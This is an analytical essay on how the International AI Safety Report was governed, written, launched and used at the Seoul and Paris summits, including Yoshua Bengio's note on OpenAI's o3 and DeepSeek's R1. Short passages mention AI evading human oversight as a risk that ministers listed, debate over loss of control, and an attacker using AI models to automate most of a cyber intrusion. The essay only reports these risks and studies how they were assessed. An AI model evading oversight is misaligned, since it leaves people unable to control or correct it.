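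The complaint about inclusion still applied to the panel, where the OECD's nominee was the only addition. The reviewers were more varied, with organisations from Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye and companies from China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But they could only comment, with no seat on the panel and no right to have a differing view printed.

Pouget and colleagues also objected that the British government had set the rules unilaterally. The UK government's page for the full report described the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts may be right. The government published the rules on the same day as the list of panel members, so the panel had little chance to negotiate them as a body before publication, but it could have accepted them later.

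The remaining complaint was about the reliance on published sources. Company reviewers could correct mistakes in the full report without sharing internal test results. The International AI Safety Report acknowledged that a lack of access to classified research made it difficult to assess biological and chemical risks comprehensively. A longer deadline would not have provided that access.

The absence of a public consultation is the only omission for which the comparison weakens the case against the deadline. Lack of time is a plausible reason for it in spring 2024. But an open call for comments could have fitted into the following months, and Bengio and the secretariat chose a confidential review by invitation instead.

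## How the writing cut-off affected the full report

The longer timetable gave the writers time to fill several gaps in the interim report, but the full report was still not up to date when it appeared. Its main text covers evidence from before 5 December 2024, 67 days before the Paris summit. Between those dates, OpenAI announced a model with much better test results than any before it, and Bengio added a two-page note about it at the front of the report.

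### Why the writing had to stop

In a report with 29 writers and dozens of reviewers, every late addition has to go back to people who have already commented on the text or be published without their seeing it. One addition can also affect several passages. The findings on cyber attacks, for example, appear in the key findings, the executive summary and their own section.

The panel also needed a stable text, because members can hardly decide whether to record an objection to a chapter that is still changing. If the 33 panel members and the 33 outside organisations reviewing the report had each sent only ten comments, the ten-person secretariat would have had 660 to sort.

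It is unclear how many of those comments arrived before 5 December. The panel's last look at the text, the final edits, the forewords and the layout probably all fell in the 55 days between the cut-off and publication, which included Christmas and New Year. Translation took longer, and the UK government did not add the executive summary in French and four other languages to its page until 18 February, a week after the Paris summit ended.

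### What OpenAI and DeepSeek did in the meantime

On 5 December, the day of the cut-off, OpenAI began a 12-day series of product announcements. It ended on 20 December with test results for o3, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked or when customers could use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024).

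A figure in Bengio's note compares o3 with earlier models on four difficult tests. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists the scores that OpenAI announced on them:

- On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, o3 solved 25.2%, while existing models solved 2%.
- On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power.
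- On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for elite students, it scored 96.7%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software engineering problems, it scored 71.7%, which was 22.8 points above o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

Bengio singled out the ARC-AGI score. François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the test, ARC Prize, noted that AI had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on it. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He also gave two details that matter for interpreting the result: OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice problems, and the higher score took 172 times as much computing power as the lower one.

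DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, nine days before the report came out. R1 was far cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. Jackson (2025), in *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, cited an estimate from *Nature* that an experiment costing over $370 with o1 would cost less than $10 with R1.

### What Bengio concluded from them

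Bengio put his note before the key findings. He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any previous model on some of the field's hardest tests, and that on some of these it had outperformed many, but not all, human experts. He said he was among the experts who had until recently thought the ARC-AGI result was out of reach.

He inferred from this that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". His main reason was inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing power to work on each problem. o3's results suggested that this could overcome some earlier limitations. Inference scaling generally makes models more expensive to use, but he took R1 as a sign that researchers were lowering the cost.

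He argued that the trends behind o3 could have "profound implications" for AI risks, because earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks. He thought the results were also relevant to jobs, energy use and loss of control, and added that people could use o3's abilities for protection as well.

Nobody had published anything about how o3 handled open-ended, real-world tasks, and he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He asked readers to treat the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". He also used o3 to illustrate what the main text calls the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI before there is much evidence about either.

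Bengio gave R1 one sentence, about cost, and did not mention that DeepSeek had made its weights available for anyone to download, which was at least as relevant to the report. The full report had a new section on the risks of open-weight models and another on the concentration of AI development in a few countries and companies, and a cheap, downloadable reasoning model was relevant to both. With nine days left, he may not have had time to say more.

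### How well the note repaired the report

The note kept the report current. Without it, the newest models in the report would have been ones like o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while DeepSeek was being widely covered in the news the week the report was published.

Bengio could also address o3 fairly easily because the report's main text already described the trend. It covered o1, which came out in September 2024, explained inference scaling, and reported that further inference scaling could bring more progress in science and software engineering. o3 was a stronger example of the same trend, so Bengio did not have to contradict the chapters.

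The text of the risk chapters stayed the same. Daggers pointed to the note from the affected passages, which included three of the key findings and the summaries of the sections on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical attacks. The cyber section still said that AI models "cannot beat human experts" at attacks and struggle with more complex scenarios, while the note said that a newer model had outperformed many human experts on some difficult tests, including a few in programming. Readers had to work out for themselves whether the statement about attacks still held.

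The writers could not have told readers much more about o3. OpenAI did not release it until April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, so there were no public studies of how useful it was to hackers. The writers had also set standards for their sources, such as describing methods clearly and discussing limitations. An announcement about a model whose workings OpenAI had not explained fell far short of those standards. With a later cut-off, o3 would probably have received a paragraph or two in the chapter on capabilities and very little in the chapters on risk.

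A bigger problem is that the note was one person's text. The contributors had agreed on a key finding that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Bengio's note moved readers towards the faster end of that range. He was careful to write "may", and developments in 2025 largely supported him. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But a sceptical adviser such as Arvind Narayanan might have described the same test results differently, and readers could not tell whether he agreed with the note.

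Bengio did not say in the note whether anyone else had reviewed it. The UK government described a "thorough review" of the report as a whole but did not mention the note. The panel may well have seen the passage on o3, since 40 days passed between that model's announcement and the report's publication. Any review of the sentence on R1 must have happened in the last nine days before publication. Knott called the update "last minute" in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of slides about the report. Bengio could at least get good advice, because two of his writers worked at Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath. The rules also gave him the final say, so he was entitled to add the note.

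At least one reader missed the difference between the note and the rest of the report. Jackson opened her article, published three days before the summit, with o3 rather than the main text. She wrote that o3 "was assessed as part of" the report by 96 experts and that the results "confirm" that more computing power improves models. Bengio had written only that they "suggest" it may help. This is a single article, but the mistake is easy to make with a note at the front of an official report.

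Bengio later seems to have set the o3 announcement aside. In October 2025, he, Clare and Prunkl marked the first Key Update with an article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which put the top FrontierMath score at the start of that year at about 10%. OpenAI had announced 25.2% for o3 the previous December. The article does not explain the difference, but its figure may cover only models that people could use. If so, the figure in the note showed AI further ahead in January 2025 than Bengio later thought it had been.

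### How the findings on cyber attacks aged

Cyber attacks are a good subject for measuring how quickly the report went out of date, because all three editions have a section on them that begins with a summary judgement.

The May 2024 interim report found "no substantial evidence yet suggesting that general-purpose AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks" in a way that could favour attackers over defenders. AI systems could pass basic tests, such as hacking a highly insecure website, but failed at multi-step tasks that required longer planning.

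By the cut-off for the full report, Bengio and the writers had changed their judgement. They now found that attackers were "beginning to use general-purpose AI for offensive cyber operations", and described the risks as "growing but currently limited". They had several new results. In tests based on a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, o1 found 79% of the vulnerabilities in a set of software, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, which was only four months older. Google's Big Sleep system had helped to discover an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. However, models without guidance still could not solve security puzzles that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes, and no published system had broken into a real network on its own.

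In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI". One AI company had disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Bengio and his co-authors knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely alone. They were unsure whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because better detection could explain some of the rise in reported attacks.

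The full report's judgement therefore held for about a year at most, but it was still reasonably sound when the Paris summit opened. o3's programming scores suggested that AI would get better at hacking, and the direct evidence came later. Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which leading models had to write a working attack on a real software vulnerability at the first attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% at the start of 2025 to almost 30% in October. If the rise was steady, the rate would have increased by four or five percentage points in any 67 days. This crude estimate suggests that a minister in Paris was working with slightly outdated information.

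The cut-off was a bigger problem for people who kept using the report after the Paris summit. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the next edition on 3 February 2026, the day it came out. By then the evidence in the existing full report was 14 months old, and only the Key Updates had supplemented it. The 67 days between the cut-off and the Paris summit made up about a sixth of that time.

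### How much of the delay was due to the summit

Review and production took 55 of those 67 days, and any report by so many people would need both. The other 12 days fell between publication and the summit, giving ministers' staff some time to read the report.

If Bengio had published the report 12 days later, on the morning the summit opened, the main text still would not have covered o3. Review and production took 55 days, so the writers would have had to stop on 17 December, three days before OpenAI announced the model. To include o3, they would have had to stop on about 21 December and publish on 14 February, three days after the summit ended. To include R1 as well, they would have had to publish in the middle of March, and the main text would then have missed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been released by that time.

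The summit prevented Bengio from waiting. Without a fixed date, he could have reopened a few sections in January, sent them back to the reviewers and published in the spring. Because governments were due to meet on 10 February, he could manage little more than a note. The loss was probably small in this case, since there was so little public evidence about o3 to put into those sections.

The summit deadline may even have made the report's evidence more recent. Busy reviewers often reply only when a deadline forces them to, and without one the 55 days could have become 100, though there is no direct evidence for this. The 2026 edition doesn't settle the matter, because it was also due before a summit, this time in India. Outside specialists read early drafts of it before the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations saw a combined draft. The edition still covered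 the intrusion disclosed in November 2025, at most about three months before publication.

### GPT-4o and the interim report

The interim report had the same problem in a milder form. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, four days before publication, and the report's introduction did not list it among its examples of the most advanced AI. The report also gave no cut-off date, so readers could not tell how recent the evidence was, and Bengio's note at the back did not mention new models.

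Someone could presumably have added GPT-4o to a list of examples, as evidently happened with AlphaFold 3 the week before, but assessing it in four days would have been much harder.

Readers of the interim report lost little from GPT-4o's absence. GPT-4o had scored only 5% on ARC-AGI, and it appears in the full report mostly as the weaker model in comparisons with o1. On questions about releasing biological weapons, for example, accuracy rose from 15% with GPT-4o to 80% with o1. The model that made the interim report look outdated was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, almost four months after the Seoul summit.

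## How the two reports were launched and what the chair said in public

The two editions were long scientific reviews published days before the summits, so most ministers and journalists probably learned what was in them from a press release, a news story or Bengio himself. These accounts did not always match the text.

### The launch in May 2024

The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the press release for the interim report, opens by claiming that the research showed the impact AI could have if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". This overstated the report's findings, because Bengio and the writers listed global coordination among several things that would affect the risks but did not compare a future with it to one without it.

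The rest of the release was closer to the report's text. Officials first mentioned benefits in healthcare and drug discovery, and then scams, disinformation and job losses. A full paragraph covered disagreement among experts about what AI could already do, how it would develop, and the likelihood of large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and a loss of control.

They were less careful about the date of the next edition. In a summary point at the top, they promised it "by the end of 2024", but further down they tied it only to the French summit, which France had already postponed to 2025. The fourth-quarter target therefore still appeared in mid-May, though perhaps only because someone forgot to update the summary point.

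Thirteen experts praised the report in the release. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called it "timely and authoritative", and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of Australia's national science agency, called it "brave and insightful". All thirteen had worked on the report, so their quotes are not independent reviews. Seven were senior advisers, five sat on the Expert Advisory Panel and one was a writer. A few mentioned this in their quotes, but officials introduced them only by their outside posts. The quotes did show that experts from China, Israel, Ukraine and the United States were willing to support the report in public, which was useful four days before a summit.

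Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel, said he was glad to see his "major suggestions" incorporated at different levels of the report "from the beginning to the final version". His comment also bears on how much influence governments had.

The ministers' forewords were warmer than the release. Donelan credited the report to the "Bletchley Effect", by which she meant the power of bringing brilliant people together. Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, titled his foreword "a Call to Action on AI Safety" and hoped that countries would find ways to reduce risk that suited both developed and developing economies. Bengio was more modest in his foreword, writing that there were "no doubt perspectives and evidence" that this first attempt had failed to capture.

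### The launch in January 2025

By the time the full report came out, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government and Peter Kyle had succeeded Donelan. The UK government opened its press release by claiming that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". It then said the report was "inspired by the UN's IPCC Report" and set a new standard for scientific rigour.

The release no longer included the experts' praise or the paragraph on their disagreements. Officials instead stressed "widespread agreement" that understanding how AI works should be a top priority. They wrote that AI could advance "at varying speeds", but did not mention that the contributors still disagreed, as they put it in the full report, "on several questions, minor and major".

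Officials also wrongly said there were 100 experts, all "put forward by" 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The full report lists 96 contributors, and governments and international bodies had nominated only the 33 on the panel. The mistake greatly exaggerated governments' involvement.

Ministers had also changed their emphasis. In May, Donelan called AI "the defining technology challenge of our time". In January, Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called it "the defining opportunity of our generation" in their joint foreword. Kyle's quote in the release was mostly about growth and public services, though he added that safety had to be "baked in from the outset".

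Chappaz had a larger part in this launch than Lee had in the earlier one. Both wrote forewords, but only Chappaz appeared in a British press release. She called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption", and the joint foreword makes the same point: "safety brings trust!" This argument let a French minister support a report about risks without contradicting the summit's focus on investment. The host government put a minister's name at the front of the report twelve days before the summit, which complicates the claim that France sidelined it. But Chappaz committed the organisers to very little, promising only that France looked forward to "continuing the discussion" in Paris.

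### From "State of the Science" to "AI Safety"

The report had four titles in fifteen months.

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | "State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI |
| 1 February 2024 | International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety |
| 17 May 2024 | International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report |

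The UK government called the change of February 2024 a re-branding and gave no reason for it. The short title already appeared in the headline of the same press release, and Lee used it in his foreword that May, so the final change mostly made an informal title official. The long title from May was kept as the subtitle of the full report, and the secretariat's email address still contained "AIStateofScience", from the original title, in 2025.

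Still, the wording matters, because "safety report" sounds more like a verdict on whether AI is safe, whereas "State of the Science" describes a review of what researchers know. The timing was also awkward, because the French had dropped "safety" from the name of their summit and the word was now more prominent in the report's title than before.

The Associated Press still used the long title on the day of the January launch. TechRepublic attributed the report to the U.K., despite the word "international" in its title, in the headline *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*.

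### How far the report resembled the IPCC's

In February 2024 the British government had compared only the project's rules with the IPCC, saying they were inspired by "best practice" there and in similar initiatives. Bengio went a little further in his blog post on the interim report, describing the whole project as inspired by the "International Panel on Climate Change". The IPCC's name actually begins with "Intergovernmental", and being intergovernmental is the main way it differs from the body behind the AI report.

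The IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet how governments endorse its reports. Scientists write the chapters through several rounds of drafting and review. Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers are most likely to read, line by line until the participating countries agree on it. The scientists attend to make sure any changes are consistent with the evidence. Once the delegates approve the summary, governments "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line.

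The panel for Bengio's report, by contrast, could only advise, and no government had to agree to any sentence of the executive summary or accept the chapters. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

The approval process gives the IPCC's summaries much of their diplomatic weight. In the chapter *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck writes that approval turns member states into active participants and creates ownership of the content. A minister whose delegates have agreed to a summary can't easily dismiss it at the next meeting. The ministers in Seoul and Paris weren't constrained in this way because their delegates hadn't agreed to a summary.

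Bengio's report did share the IPCC's method. Both review existing research instead of producing new findings, involve experts nominated by governments, and are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so "inspired by" is a fair description. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin also put it well when it called the interim report "an apparent attempt to emulate that model".

The comparison becomes misleading when people infer from it that governments endorsed the findings. British officials encouraged this inference by describing the interim report as "supported by over 30 nations" and the full report as "mandated by" them. Both phrases are defensible because those countries had agreed to have the report written, but that didn't mean they agreed with its findings.

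The lack of an approval process also had advantages. No country could remove a sentence it disliked, and the writers did not have to find wording on loss of control that the US and China would both accept. Bengio wanted it this way, and wrote in both forewords that it had been important to him for the scientists to have "complete independence".

### Whether it was a handbook

The other launch claim, the British government's promise of a "global handbook", is harder to defend. A handbook normally tells people how to do something, and Bengio's mandate barred him from telling governments what to do. On the day the government made that promise, he told the Associated Press that the aim was not to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems or anything", according to Carrier Management's version of the story.

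The chapters on technical methods come closest to the description. They cover ways to test models, train them to be more trustworthy and monitor them in use, but also cover the shortcomings of each method. An official could learn the options from these chapters but would still have to choose among them. Kyle and Chappaz described the report better in their foreword, as "a global reference point".

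The phrase spread anyway. Mila, where Bengio was scientific director, repeated it in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), along with the IPCC comparison and the mistake about who had nominated the experts.

### What the press reported

Coverage of the interim report focused on uncertainty. On 17 May 2024, Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, described it for the Canadian outlet The Logic as "the world's highest-stakes literature review". He wrote that the report had found AI was moving very fast in an unclear direction, and he called the risks it covered "well-worn". He ended the article with other AI safety news, that OpenAI was dissolving the team responsible for the safety of its future models.

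The next morning, the Canadian outlet rdnewsnow ran the headline *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory 'remarkably uncertain'* (2024). Computer Weekly, a trade publication, took the same angle in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Its opening sentence repeats the government's phrase "lack of universal agreement among AI experts" almost word for word, so the press release evidently shaped at least some of the coverage. The article also quotes Marietje Schaake's praise for the report and mentions her post at Stanford, but not that she was one of the report's senior advisers.

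News coverage in January 2025 gave more prominence to danger. The Associated Press began its story of 29 January with AI "fueling widespread job losses, enabling terrorism or running amok", although it later reported that the experts disagreed and made no recommendations. Silicon Republic's headline the next day was "The stakes are high", a phrase that had also appeared in the interim report. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published*, also from 30 January, still stressed how little the experts could say for certain, and gave more space to jobs, inequality and the concentration of AI in a few countries than to loss of control.

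The launch also fell in the week when DeepSeek's cheap chatbot was alarming American investors and politicians. The Associated Press connected the two events, noting that China and the United States both backed the report while competing for supremacy in AI. The timing was unplanned, as the report was originally due by the end of December, several weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek helped the report get press coverage, because it gave journalists a reason to write about AI but also took up space that the report might otherwise have had. The summits helped more clearly, because the articles in The Logic, the Associated Press and Computer Weekly all explained the report partly by referring to the next summit.

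### What Bengio said in his own name

Bengio was already a public advocate when the British government appointed him. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had released a first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper on how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. The journal *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report and one day before the Seoul summit.

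The University of Oxford (2024) publicised the paper as a message to world leaders ahead of the summit. In its announcement, one co-author complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. The university offered journalists interviews with Sören Mindermann, who was also scientific lead of the interim report. Three of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, co-wrote the paper. Some of the same people therefore gave governments a neutral review and a call for regulation within four days.

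Bengio (2024) was more restrained in a June blog post, which he published in English and French. Most of the post summarises the interim report, and he noted that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". He gave his own views mainly at the end, where he wrote that societies should use their "collective agency" as soon as possible, since nobody knew when AI would reach human level.

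At the January launch, the chair kept to his role. "Of course, nobody has a crystal ball," he told the Associated Press. He said some scenarios were very beneficial and others "terrifying", and he wanted policymakers and the public to take stock of the uncertainty.

A week later, Bengio spoke more freely to Sky News in London, where he was receiving an engineering prize. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, quotes him as saying that the effort was going into winning the race and not into avoiding "something that blows up in our face". Bengio said military and economic competition made cutting corners on safety "unavoidable". Yann LeCun of Meta, who was receiving the same prize, told Clarke that no machine was nearly as smart as a house cat. LeCun thought DeepSeek had shown that nobody would dominate AI for long.

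On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, Bengio presented the full report at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a university in Paris. He called for heavier international regulation and more research on safety, according to the Agence France-Presse story in Free Malaysia Today. The table shows some of his remarks there alongside the full report.

| Subject | Full report | Bengio at the ENS |
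|---|---|---|
| New risks | "evidence of additional risks is gradually emerging" | "proof is steadily appearing of additional risks" |
| Loss of control | Experts' views range from implausible to likely | His greatest fear was that "humanity could disappear within 10 years" |
| Regulation | No specific policies recommended | "Without government intervention, I don't know how we're going to get through this" |
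| DeepSeek | R1 is a sign that researchers are lowering costs | It "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" |

The difference on new risks is small and may come from translation, since the French *preuve* can mean either proof or evidence. The differences on loss of control and regulation are real. Bengio did not give a probability for human extinction, and he could fear it while thinking it unlikely. But he was presenting a document whose contributors disagreed about whether losing control of AI was plausible, and he told the audience he didn't know why more people did not share his fear.

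This may not have been typical of Bengio's talks. John McDermid, a senior adviser to the report, heard him present it in Paris around the same time, possibly on the same occasion. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) recalled that Bengio summarized capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them. McDermid did not mention extinction, and wrote that Bengio seemed most concerned about the pace of change since the writing had ended.

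### Whether an outspoken chair was a problem

In 2010 a committee led by Harold Shapiro reviewed the IPCC and criticised some of its spokespeople for "straying into advocacy", which could "only hurt IPCC's credibility", as Inside Climate News reported in *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. If the British government wanted the comparison with the IPCC, it was reasonable to judge Bengio by the same standard. A government that disliked regulation could say that Bengio had wanted regulation all along and had the final say on the wording.

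The disclaimer states that the report does not represent the chair's views, but also that he has "ultimate responsibility for it". These statements are compatible, because a chair can be responsible for summarising other people's views fairly. But the full report also included his two-page personal note on o3, which gave his own view. Readers had to work out that the disclaimer did not really apply to that note.

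Bengio's opinions did not dominate the report. He had published them before his appointment, so nobody could claim to have been misled, and he included both the view that loss of control was implausible and the view that it was likely. The committee that reviewed the IPCC had objected to support for "specific climate policies", whereas Agence France-Presse reported only a general call from Bengio for more regulation and research. His views were also not the only departure from strict neutrality. In the interim report's conclusion, the contributors jointly invoked the precautionary principle to argue for an "urgent need" to put resources into addressing the risks.

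His fame also brought attention to the report, a literature review that would probably have drawn fewer journalists under a less famous chair. The Logic called it "Bengio's landmark report" in a headline, and the Associated Press built much of its story around an interview with him.

The attention from the ENS talk was less useful because some of the coverage attributed Bengio's opinions to the report. Free Malaysia Today stated in a photo caption that the International AI Safety Report had "pushed for tighter regulations", which Bengio had done but the report had not. Clarke, writing for Sky News, called Bengio the report's "author", which made his views even harder to distinguish from the report's. These are only two articles, but both appeared in the week before the summit, when delegates were most likely to be reading about the report. Talk of extinction within ten years was also far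 bleaker than anything Ciarán Seoighe had objected to in the interim report.

Bengio kept his two roles apart in the text and at the January launch, but much less well at the ENS. He broke no rule there, because the principles and procedures required reports to be "neutral on policy issues" but did not limit what the chair could say when presenting one. He could have given the same opinions in a separate talk, or at least on a separate day.

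## What the Seoul and Paris summits did with the reports

Ministers in Seoul had the interim report on their agenda and mentioned it in their closing statement. Nine months later, the Paris closing statement did not mention the full report, though Bengio presented it at events around the summit. The difference is hard to explain because the host, the guest list and the American government had all changed since Seoul.

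### The ministers' session in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired an online meeting of leaders. Ministers met in person the next day, and the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

Bengio said the interim report was delivered on 22 May. He did not say who was present, but it was very probably the ministers. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), put the report on the agenda of the ministers' first session. Participants were to use it to discuss the risks of current and near-future models, ways to reduce those risks, and the next steps for the full report. The guests were representatives of the 30 countries, the EU and the UN that were taking part in the report, and people from industry, universities and civil society.

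The report had a friendly audience. Most of the governments there had nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel. One co-chair, Michelle Donelan, had commissioned the report, and the other, Lee Jong-Ho, had written one of its forewords. Donelan had predicted in the UK government press release that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the discussions, and as co-chair she could make sure that it did. The agenda shows that the hosts planned to discuss the report, which had been out for five days, but not that any minister had read it.

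### What governments signed in Seoul

Governments agreed on three texts at the Seoul summit, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all three in full.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, the best known of the Seoul summit's documents. In it, they looked forward to a final report from the UN's advisory body on AI but did not mention Bengio's report. They also welcomed an annex, the Statement of Intent on AI safety science, and dealt with Bengio's work there.

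In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the original of that annex, the same leaders affirmed their intention to draw on shared scientific assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report, "to guide and align our respective ...". This is the most ambitious statement about the report that any government signed at either summit, because it describes a use for the findings. But the leaders stated only an intention, left themselves free to decide when using the report was appropriate, and added that any use had to fit their own rules.

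On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Ministerial Statement. They wrote that they "note the publication" of the interim report, resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk, and looked forward to the final version before the French summit. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. The ministers used warmer language for the hosts, whose efforts they "commend" one paragraph earlier. China did not sign, even though Chinese experts had worked on the report.

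The smaller group therefore promised more than the larger one, which is normal for such texts. It is more surprising that France signed all three. President Macron's government had agreed in May 2024 that such assessments should guide policy, and had looked forward to receiving this one before its own summit.

The ministers also wrote that AI might pose severe risks by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. The interim report covers both risks, but the ministers may not have taken them from it. Governments had been discussing the same dangers since Bletchley, and diplomats usually negotiate most of a statement before the ministers arrive.

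### The plan for Paris

The French Foreign Ministry's outline of the summit, *AI Action Summit* (2025), does not mention the report. It lists five themes: AI in public services, its effect on jobs, its role in innovation and culture, how far people can trust it, and how countries should govern it together. It also lists three objectives: to give many more people access to safe and reliable AI, to make AI less damaging to the environment, and to govern it effectively and inclusively.

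The omission is weak evidence by itself, because the ministry first published the page on 22 January 2025, a week before the report came out, and the page does not list individual sessions. The order of events is more informative. The organisers put the science first, with a research conference on 6 and 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique, just outside Paris. Cultural events filled the weekend. The first day in the Grand Palais, 10 February, was mostly about solutions that AI could offer, and heads of state and government met there on the 11th. Under this plan, a review of scientific evidence belonged in the previous week, and Bengio did present his at the ENS on 6 February.

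The organisers' plans did include the report's subject. Guillaume Poupard, the envoy for "trusted AI", led a track that involved more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, according to the AI Action Summit press kit. The track was to work on the effect of AI on cyber security and on "identifying and controlling the serious risks" from malicious use. The International AI Safety Report had just reviewed the evidence on those risks.

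Macron closed the first day with a speech about investment. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), records him announcing €109 billion for AI in France, praising the country's nuclear electricity and promising to build data centres as fast as France had restored Notre-Dame. "Let's rush," he told the audience. He did not mention the report, but he was speaking to investors and entrepreneurs, and he left regulation and the public interest for the leaders' meeting the next day.

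### What governments signed in Paris

The leaders' meeting ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not name the report either, although the report was a product of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The signatories praised those summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there.

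The signatories of the Paris statement acknowledged other AI initiatives by name, including the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, the Global Digital Compact and the G7's Hiroshima process. They also wanted scientific advice, and reaffirmed a commitment to set up a new body to provide it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the UN.

| Text | Signatories | Treatment of the report |
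|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not named; the leaders welcomed the Statement of Intent |
| Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same | Named as an example of assessments that should guide policy |
| Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Interim report noted; full report awaited |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Not named |

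The Canadian list has 58 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 two days after the summit, so a few may have joined late. China signed this time. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had signed in Seoul, 21 are on the Canadian list. The missing six are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

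### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Britain did not sign because, according to a government spokesperson quoted by Wildeford, the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it. The full report has long sections on cyber attacks and biological weapons, so citing it would have partly addressed the second complaint. But the spokesperson did not mention the report, and there is no sign that Britain made citing it a condition of signing.

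Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in their RUSI commentary, thought the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. That is a generous reading, because the government may also have preferred not to sign something Washington had rejected. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, as Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* pointed out.

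The American reason is less certain. In his RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many people attributed the refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion, but he called this speculation. He also cited a Times report that the US had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the Times was right, the US got only one of its three demands, because the final statement omits existential risk but refers several times to the UN and has a passage on energy and the environment. The French organisers might well have left out existential risk anyway. Vice President Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, so a reference to the International AI Safety Report would probably not have won him over.

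### Where Bengio presented the full report

The UK government states on its page for the report that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris". This is true only if the events around the summit count as part of it. Participants and organisers described several occasions that week when Bengio discussed the report, but none of them said he did so on a stage in the Grand Palais.

One was a side event, a forum called "Governing in the Age of AI" held by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former British prime minister. In a session called "Advancing the Science of AI Safety", Bengio appeared with Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on AI policy, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain.

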